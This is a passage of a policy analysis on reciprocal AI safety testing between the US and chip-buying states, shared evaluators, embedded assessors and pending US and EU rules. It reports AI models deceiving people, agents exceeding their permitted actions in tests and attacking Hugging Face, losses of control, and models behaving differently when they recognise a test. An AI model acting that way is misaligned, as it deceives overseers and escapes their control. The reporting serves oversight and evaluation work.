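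An international promise about what private developers will do needs domestic law to enforce it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is a closer parallel. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners, and President Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court upheld its refusal because the president could not turn that international obligation into domestic law by memorandum. A developer that had never agreed to a safety test could similarly argue that the president cannot require one just because the United States promised it abroad.

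A president could turn to older statutes. The 2023 Biden order used the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to require reports of large training runs, and a president could try that again for as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. In June, export controls took two Anthropic models off the market. But Congress wrote neither law to govern the release of models at home, and a developer could challenge either use in court.

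The nuclear offer had a firmer legal basis. The Senate consented to the voluntary-offer agreement in 1980, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could require the companies it licensed to accept inspections. PolicyRisk's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* describes the current regulation, under which selected companies must report their nuclear material and admit inspectors. The commission estimates that the paperwork takes ten respondents a total of 3,234 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time for each. No federal agency licenses frontier developers, so a comparable promise about AI would have no such authority behind it.

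A president can usually withdraw alone from an international commitment that a predecessor made alone. President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after President Obama concluded it without seeking congressional approval. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A domestic statute is more durable because it stays in force until Congress repeals it, even if the international agreement behind it has ended.

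A statute is not always enough to secure a reciprocal commitment. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many American companies to report who really owned them, information the United States would need to reciprocate under FATCA. The OECD rated the United States "largely compliant" with its standards in 2018 (OECD, 2026). According to the accounting firm Eide Bailly, the OECD's June 2026 review found that lawsuits and an interim Treasury rule had eroded American progress. The Treasury has since permanently ended the duty for American companies and will delete the information they reported (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business Owners*). Congress did not repeal the act, but it had allowed the Treasury to grant exemptions, and a later administration exempted nearly everyone it covered. An AI testing statute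 meant to reassure foreign governments should state the duty itself and leave officials little power to waive it.

### The American lead, secrets and delay

American developers would object that testing delays them but not their Chinese competitors, who are outside the agreement. If a developer releases a frontier model every six months, a 30-day test takes up a sixth of that cycle. The developer would mostly lose revenue, however, because it can train its next model while CAISI examines the last one. It can also submit unfinished versions for early testing. The June order already contemplates a 30-day review for models with strong hacking skills. The objection is much stronger against a mutual limit on the size of training runs, which would directly hold back American research but not China's. Reciprocity with the UAE cannot solve that problem, and Washington would be unwise to offer chip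 buyers such a limit while China remained free of it.

Governments and companies both worry about disclosing secrets. A notice of training reveals when a competitor's model will be ready, and a test result may show a hostile government what the model can do. The nuclear agreements offer some tested remedies, such as confidentiality rules and the inspection of sensitive designs on the owner's premises. Their national-security exclusion would be harder to copy. Officials can list a power reactor and leave out a warhead plant because the two are in different places, but the same frontier model may write advertising copy for one customer and plan military operations for another. If Washington excluded every model that the Pentagon used, the clause might cover no important American model. Washington could instead exclude particular military versions and classified tests, and still submit the general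 model.

Identical duties would also fall unevenly, because the countries complete different numbers of frontier training runs. If American companies completed ten a year and Emirati companies one, the United States would have to conduct ten tests for each Emirati test. With Malaysia, which has no frontier developer, the United States would accept a real duty in return for a hypothetical one. An American senator might call that a poor trade. A Malaysian minister might call the equality symbolic, since American experts would write the test and Malaysia could not enforce the American commitment.

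The senator compares countries, but developers are the ones who could complain of unfair treatment, and each would face one test per model. The United States and Britain accepted a similar imbalance when they opened as many nuclear sites to inspection as all the treaty's other members combined. The agency could manage that number by inspecting a sample. AI testers could not, because a model they skipped might be the dangerous one. For small partners, diffuse reciprocity works better than separate bargains. Washington would accept one standard towards all chip buyers, and Malaysia would accept the same standard before it had any developers to test. The minister's worry about who writes the test is reasonable, and using joint evaluators might address it.

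Thirteen years passed between Johnson's nuclear safeguards pledge and the agreement's entry into force. Hanks reports in *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations* that the Additional Protocol, signed in 1998, took effect in 2009. Chips bought today will be obsolete well within eleven years. Yet West Germany and Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and 1976, before the agreement took effect, so they evidently thought the American promise good enough to act on. The FATCA partners are still waiting for legislation they were promised in similar terms, which gives a chip buyer reason to ask for a date. Still, waiting for Congress before requiring any tests abroad would be worse, because people would be exposed to the danger in the meantime.

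### Matching the form to the complaint

The hypocrisy objection is the easiest to answer, because a sincere attempt to legislate may be enough. A staged agreement could therefore answer it from the day of signature if the president fought for the necessary bill. A president who signed but then neglected the bill would be more open to the charge of hypocrisy than before, having now promised in writing to do what critics had only said should be done.

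Equivalent obligations end the unfair treatment if they are about as likely as the Emirati ban to keep a failed model off the market. Staged obligations leave the Emirati developer with a justified grievance until the second stage begins. An early start date for that stage reduces the grievance, and a secure supply of chips is fair compensation for it.

An American statute would do more for the credibility of reciprocal obligations than the choice between identical and equivalent duties. Identical duties have some advantage because a foreign official can compare the two texts, whereas judging equivalence requires assessing fines and auditors in an unfamiliar legal system. But identical duties that rest on a president's signature would last only until a president changed course, and buyers who remember the AI Diffusion Rule would expect that.

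For testing, the most defensible arrangement is a staged agreement that leads to equivalent duties in an American statute. Limits on the size of training runs are unsuitable for any of the three forms while China does not take part. If Washington wants a testing term in G42's renewal next April, it will almost certainly have to begin with the staged form, because Congress is very unlikely to pass a testing law by then. G42's lawyers should therefore give priority to the clause on missed deadlines.

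## Shared evaluation bodies

A reciprocal clause leaves open who runs the tests. In the example of Texas and Abu Dhabi, CAISI examined one model and an Emirati agency the other, so each government had to trust testers who worked for its counterpart. A *shared evaluator*, a public or private body that tests models for more than one government, would examine both. Developers in every participating country would give it access to their models before release, preferably including versions without the safeguards that make models refuse dangerous requests. Its staff would run tests that the governments had agreed on beforehand and send every government the same report.

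### Degrees of sharing

Governments can also share less than this. They might agree only on *common test methods* and let each country go on testing its own developers' models. Even that would help, because small choices of method can reverse a result. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a tester who allowed three attempts would have seen nothing but failures with a probability of

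0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34 per cent.

The figure is 70 per cent with a single attempt. Two honest agencies could run the same test and disagree about whether the model was dangerous, only because one stopped after fewer attempts.

Under *mutual recognition*, each government accepts the other's test results, which spares developers a second round of tests. Aviation regulators do this with aircraft, but the arrangement depends on trust. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft without waiting for the American regulator that had certified it. A foreign government asked to rely on CAISI would have a further reason for doubt, since CAISI cannot make a developer submit a model.

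In *joint testing*, experts from several governments examine the same model and compare their findings, so no government has to rely on work it did not see. An *independent international body* would go furthest. It would have its own staff, budget and standing right of access, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nobody has created one for AI, and the proposals conflict. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a US-led forum to set standards and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a US standards body, while Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety. A US-led body would do little to reassure a foreign developer who already suspects Washington of favouring American companies.

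### The international network

So far governments have developed common methods and done some joint testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, and Britain's role as coordinator, after a meeting in San Diego. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

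No Gulf state belongs to the network, and Singapore is the only member among the five countries for which the November chip rule requires licences because of diversion. The buyers most likely to face American safety terms therefore have almost no say in how the network tests models.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have held three joint exercises. In the pilot, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks of school mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge. According to the network, the teams met weekly and recorded choices such as how random and how long the model's answers could be, so that they could discuss how these affected the scores. The pilot was a trial of testing methods, and none of the benchmarks measured dangerous capabilities.

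The second exercise, which the network describes in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, which matters to a country like Malaysia, where a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Malay. Automated graders also did not always agree with human ones. The third exercise, described in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), covered the risk that AI agents might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or help with cyberattacks. The testers were more interested in how to test agents than in how particular models performed.

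The United States is not among the nine participants that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names for the exercise on agents, nor is it on the published list for the exercise on languages. Its companies build the strongest models, but the US government took part in the pilot on an open model that anyone could download and apparently not in the later work on safeguards and agents.

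In July 2026 the network completed its first guide for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide's advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and putting enough effort into finding out what a model can do. An Emirati agency could adopt the guide without joining the network, but the guide is not binding and does not give anyone access to a model.

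### British testers and American models

Individual institutes have gone much further than the network. AISI has roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and have induced models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

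American developers have voluntarily let a foreign government body, Britain's AISI, examine their models. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported working with AISI and CAISI to test and strengthen their safeguards. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only body outside the United States given the model to judge its safety, according to CEPA. Within a week, AISI published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. In August it found that AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had gone beyond what they were permitted to do during its tests, according to The Next Web.

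The official could still say that the arrangement is fragile. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency fared somewhat better, as it began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

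Only days earlier, OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so one missed model did not amount to a general withdrawal. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex nevertheless concluded that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

### Washington's limits on sharing

On 24 September, three weeks after Anthropic's decision, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" and said Washington wanted to secure American systems first.

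On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Reuters account, carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), adds that neither company nor Trump's representatives had immediately responded. The reported reversal leaves open whether the administration's unpublished testing framework restricts such sharing, which Conner was still asking two days later.

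The September request may have applied that framework or been unrelated to it. In October, officials may have changed a rule or only chosen not to enforce it against a close intelligence ally. Nothing in the reports indicates that the permission extends to the UAE or Malaysia.

How much a limit would damage a shared evaluator depends on the form of the limit. If Washington only insisted on testing first, for up to the 30 days that the June order contemplates, the evaluator could tolerate the delay, provided it received the model early enough before release. If a developer launched on the day the American review ended, the evaluator would have no chance to influence the release. If Washington could refuse access altogether, the evaluator would see every Emirati model but only the American models that US officials agreed to share. A foreign developer would then have much the same complaint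 about unequal treatment as before, and the involvement of an international institution would make that treatment look more legitimate.

The US government has already shown that it can cut off access overnight. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the June export controls on Anthropic's models barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because, as the University of Surrey notes, it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. An evaluator with British or Emirati staff would have lost access too, even if its contract with Anthropic guaranteed it.

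The Surrey researchers recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee for a shared evaluator should exempt the evaluator's staff from such orders and specify what happens if Washington breaks it. In that case, the evaluator could stop sending the results of its tests on Emirati models to the United States, but it should keep testing them, since stopping would endanger outsiders.

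### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator with a right of access may still see too little. In autumn 2026, two American developers let outside assessors work inside their companies, and the published terms show what the parties to a shared evaluator would have to agree on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

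The table compares three of these arrangements. Its details come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

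| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
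| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | Nothing about internal-only models |

Depth of access is the most obvious difference. Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

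The ban on publishing about internal-only models could keep serious findings from the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were experimental models under test. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model that OpenAI had not released, it could not include the finding in its public report, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get the full version. A shared evaluator needs to give its full reports to someone outside the company, namely the participating governments.

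METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR writes that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR used its right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

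Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern would be stronger for a shared evaluator, because some of the governments reading its reports own a competitor, as Saudi Arabia owns Humain. So the governments should receive the findings, the method and a statement of what the evaluator left out, while the evaluator keeps details of how a company trains its models confidential.

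Delaying a report can suppress its findings as effectively as redacting them. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure periods before assessors publish. That is reasonable when the company still has to fix a weakness the report describes, but a developer that could postpone a bad report until after launch would keep it from affecting the launch. A shared evaluator should limit the delay to a fixed number of days that applies equally in Texas and Abu Dhabi.

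### Conditions for a fair evaluator

A shared evaluator would answer most of the charge against Washington if it met three conditions:

1. It tests American and foreign models of similar capability with the same access and at the same stage.
2. Recipient states help to choose the tests.
3. A bad result has comparable consequences on both sides.

METR has already tested competitors on the same terms, examining Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. All four companies are American and took part voluntarily, but nothing in the method would exclude a company from Abu Dhabi.

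The choice of tests deserves as much attention as the access. Washington's review tests only for hacking skill, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A Gulf government might put more weight on attacks against desalination plants, and Malaysia on safeguards that fail in Malay. If Washington chose every test, its partners could reasonably suspect it of choosing the ones its own companies pass.

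The hardest part of setting up a shared evaluation body is attaching consequences to its results. France's evaluation institute advises testers with few resources to establish first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. Governments that share an evaluator should do the same before it gets access to a model. They could agree, for example, that none of them will buy a model that has failed until the developer has corrected it. This is weaker than a ban on release, but it would affect both American and Emirati developers, and a president could do much of it without a new statute.

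If the evaluator instead examined only foreign models, it could still be impartial in its testing and draw experts from ten countries. Its reports would help Washington enforce buyers' commitments by making it harder to cheat. But even if every finding were correct, the arrangement would be unfair because American models would not be examined. A developer in Abu Dhabi would have the same grievance as if the Commerce Department had done the testing.

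An evaluator that tests every company's models but cannot block their release comes much closer. AISI cannot stop a release, yet its reports have exposed weaknesses that developers might have preferred to describe themselves. If publicity were the only penalty, companies in both countries would face it, and foreign officials could see how American models performed.

The governments reading the evaluator's report would have unequal power to act on it. If G42's model and OpenAI's both failed the same test, the Commerce Department could hold up G42's next shipment of chips, while the UAE could do very little to OpenAI. G42 would suffer far more even though the evaluator had treated both companies alike. To prevent this, Washington could promise not to use a result against a foreign buyer unless it would also restrict an American model with the same result. After its action against Mythos and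 Fable in June, it could not plausibly claim that it lacks the means to do so.

This arrangement would also help with the other two complaints. A government that opens its own companies' models to foreign testers has a much better answer to the charge of hypocrisy, even if Congress has passed no binding rules. Buyers would also more readily believe that Washington cares about the results if they had seen it act on a bad one at home.

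### Leaks, capture, staff and missed dangers

To test whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, evaluators need the right questions and the ability to recognise correct answers. A file of those questions and answers would be useful to a terrorist, and each additional government that holds it is another place from which it could leak. Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold data on weapons, hacking and ways to defeat a model's safeguards. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* urges that security concerns should not obstruct safety-critical evaluation, and RUSI (2026) weighs the security risks of different levels of access. If the evaluator keeps the questions and raw answers and shares only scores, working with ten governments need not create much more risk than working with one. Keeping the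 questions secret also prevents developers from training their models to pass.

The United States could capture a shared evaluator, since it would supply most of the models and could threaten to withhold them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors for the domestic review. These centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, but the Pentagon sponsors them, so they would not reassure Abu Dhabi. American officials may instead fear foreign control. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, in which case foreign institutes that depend on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A body that gave the United States no influence would probably never get access to an American model. A workable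 compromise would give Washington a large say over security procedures and staff vetting, but no more than an equal vote on which tests to run and what the report concludes.

Developers can capture an evaluator too. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. A shared evaluator could charge every developer a fee set by a fixed formula, so no company could punish a bad report by taking its business elsewhere.

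Staff are scarce, but the numbers are less daunting than they seem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at Anthropic at two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or 27.5 weeks of work on essentially one question. If American companies completed ten frontier models a year and Emirati companies one, and the evaluator asked four questions of that depth about each, it would need

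11 × 4 × 27.5 = 1,210 weeks of work,

which is about 27 people at 45 weeks a year. That is barely a quarter of AISI's staff. The work would come in bursts, however. To finish one model in 30 days, the evaluator would need about 26 people on it at once, and twice as many if two developers planned to release in the same month. Few recipient states could assemble such a team for the one or two models their companies train, so the shortage is an argument for sharing.

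No evaluator can promise to find every danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that much of the risk lies in a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A shared evaluator that received each model a month before launch would face all these problems. It would need access during training on both sides, which is much more than AISI has ever had.

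Governments that rely on one evaluator also share its blind spots. If a team overlooks a certain danger one time in five, two teams working independently would both overlook it only one time in 25. Teams that follow the same guide will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain from a second team is smaller, but still worth having. CAISI, AISI and any Emirati agency should therefore keep the right to repeat tests and run different ones. Developers should also keep looking for dangers themselves, even when a report is good, because they work with a model for months before any outsider sees it.

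## Duties placed on developers wherever they train

A shared evaluator can find the same danger in a model from Texas and one from Abu Dhabi, but someone has to require both developers to submit their models and act on the results. Governments can promise each other to impose these duties. A government can also pass a law that applies directly to developers, requiring any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to submit it for testing, wherever the company's headquarters and computers are.

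### What happens to premise 3

Premise 3, that a state may not demand of others what it does not accept itself, applies only to demands one state makes of another. Under a developer-based rule, Washington asks nothing of the UAE. It requires the same test of G42 as of OpenAI, regardless of nationality. Accepting premise 3 therefore gives a critic no grounds to object to the rule.

A duty placed on developers wherever they train works only if it binds American developers in practice as well as in its wording. A duty on "every developer that buys its chips under an export licence" mentions no nationality, but it would not cover companies that train in Texas, because Nvidia needs no export licence to sell chips there. A general rule would also fail if officials enforced it only abroad.

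The law can reach a developer outside the country through its nationality, its customers or its chips.

### American companies abroad

States may regulate what their own companies do abroad. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, for example, forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. For twenty years American exporters complained that their European competitors could pay bribes freely and sometimes deduct them from tax. The United States pressed other governments to adopt the ban it already imposed on its own companies, and in 1997 most rich countries signed a convention that required it. In February 2025, however, President Trump paused new enforcement of the act, saying that it put American companies at a disadvantage.

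Congress has to be explicit if it wants a law to apply abroad. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on employment discrimination did not protect Ali Boureslan, an American who worked for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia, because the statute did not clearly extend there. Congress amended the law within months to cover such workers, except where obeying it would break the host country's law. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Court added that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough.

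Applying such duties to companies' foreign subsidiaries causes more friction with other governments. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop the European subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered one of them to deliver its compressors anyway, and the administration dropped the measure within months.

A law based on a developer's nationality would bind OpenAI in Abu Dhabi but not G42, which is based there. On its own, such a law would reverse the double standard and give American developers reason to complain.

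### The European Union's rules

Market-access law covers both companies if they want to sell in the same market. The European Union's AI Act is the leading example. According to CSIS, the EU rushed to change its draft after ChatGPT appeared so that it would cover generative models. The Act's rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether it is based in Paris, San Francisco or Riyadh. Companies based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

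The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed performs 10^25 operations in under six days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

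A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Companies that decline to sign it must show the Commission another way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older ones into compliance. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California can impose for a violation. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers, but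 leading American developers already have binding safety duties in Europe that US federal law does not impose.

The AI Act does not cap the size of a training run, and its reach depends on whether the developer wants European customers. A model that a company sells only in the Gulf, or uses only for its own research, can fall outside the Act.

### The same conditions for every chip user

A testing condition on chip exports can reach developers who do not want American or European customers. But the Commerce Department's export powers do not cover ordinary sales inside the United States, so the department would need a new statute to attach the same condition to those sales.

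Congress would also have to place the duty on whoever trains the model. A condition on buyers would miss much of the American industry, because OpenAI rents most of its computing power and Google trains on chips of its own design. Data centre operators would have to check that their large customers had complied, and the law would have to drop the kind of exclusion that the November rule gives to companies with American headquarters.

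Any developer that hasn't done the test could be denied new advanced chips until it does. That would hurt a company in Riyadh about as much as one in San Francisco, whereas a California court might have no practical way to collect a fine from the Saudi company. But withholding chips works slowly, because a developer with a full data centre could train for another year or two before it fell behind.

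### The federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to bind American developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary of a revised version in November, but not the full text.

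According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each bill creates a regulator in the Commerce Department, sets up a system for evaluating advanced models and lets the government block dangerous ones. The table compares the bills and shows which gaps each would fill in federal law on testing, reporting and restricting training. Details marked "July" come from the original FRONTIER Act and may change in the revision.

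| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary | New regulator, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order (July) |
| Limits on training | Possible limits on inputs or on growth in capabilities | None reported | Suspension in an emergency (July) |
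| Start | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | Not reported | Incident reports after about 180 days; frameworks and audits after a year (July) |
| Federal gaps filled | Testing, reporting and training | Testing; release but not training | Reporting; testing in part; training only in an emergency |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the bills. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release, and the model would have to meet government standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could also make developers observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development, and keep a specified level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. If the United States sought limits on foreign training runs, this is the only one of the bills that would provide a regular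 domestic counterpart. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also lists incident reporting and civil penalties.

MONITOR would require a licence for each release. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does through pressure. American developers would at least know whom to apply to. A foreign government that wanted to compare its own companies' terms with theirs would also know who licenses them.

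The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed reporting rules. Unlike California's law, it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report each incident. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and under the bill it would have had to report any that involved models above the threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation, so a developer that concealed an incident for a month could owe $30 million.

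The July bill requires testing more indirectly. It sets out three levels of duty, and the heaviest apply only to "very large" developers, those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI in the past three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that there are roughly five. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. The verifier proposes its own methods, and the government approves them when it grants the licence. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards.

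None of the three published descriptions settles how far these duties extend beyond American territory. The July bill covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", whatever its home country. That clearly includes an Emirati company that sells its model to Americans. After *Morrison*, however, that phrase alone would probably not cover a model the same company trained and sold only in the Gulf. Neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor Hashim and colleagues' account of that act and MONITOR mentions training abroad. If the sponsors want the duties to apply wherever a developer trains, they should say so in the text.

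### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows the July bill still pending in committee. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but in a friendlier Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) puts the Democrats at 256 of 435 House seats and 55 of 100 Senate seats, with a few races undecided, and predicts that AI will top the agenda in January.

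Those majorities are not enough to enact a law over the president's opposition. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats need five Republican senators. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one.

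Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, but Republicans are about to lose control of the House agenda. Trump might still sign a modest bill after another serious incident, or if its sponsors attached it to something he wanted.

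Industry groups have wanted one national rulebook. The July FRONTIER Act offered them part of it by stopping states from adding certain new duties, but all three current proposals let stronger state laws stand. That pleases the states' defenders but gives companies less reason to support a federal law. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, so the sponsors probably could not revive broad pre-emption.

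Reporting and audits therefore have the best chance of becoming federal law in the next two years, and limits on training have the worst. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. Foreign buyers would have to wait until then to see whether the government intended to enforce it.

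American courts might also undo part of the equality between domestic and foreign developers. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that developers are likely to challenge a government approval system for models as a restraint on free speech, but they expect a well-designed system to survive, partly because the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. If a developer did win, the decision might free only American companies. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so G42 could remain bound by a duty that no longer applied to OpenAI. Congress could prevent this with a clause ending the foreign duty whenever a court strikes down the domestic one.

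### The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading developers held something back in the autumn of 2026. A law may seem unnecessary if leading developers voluntarily hold back dangerous models.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, acknowledged that it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

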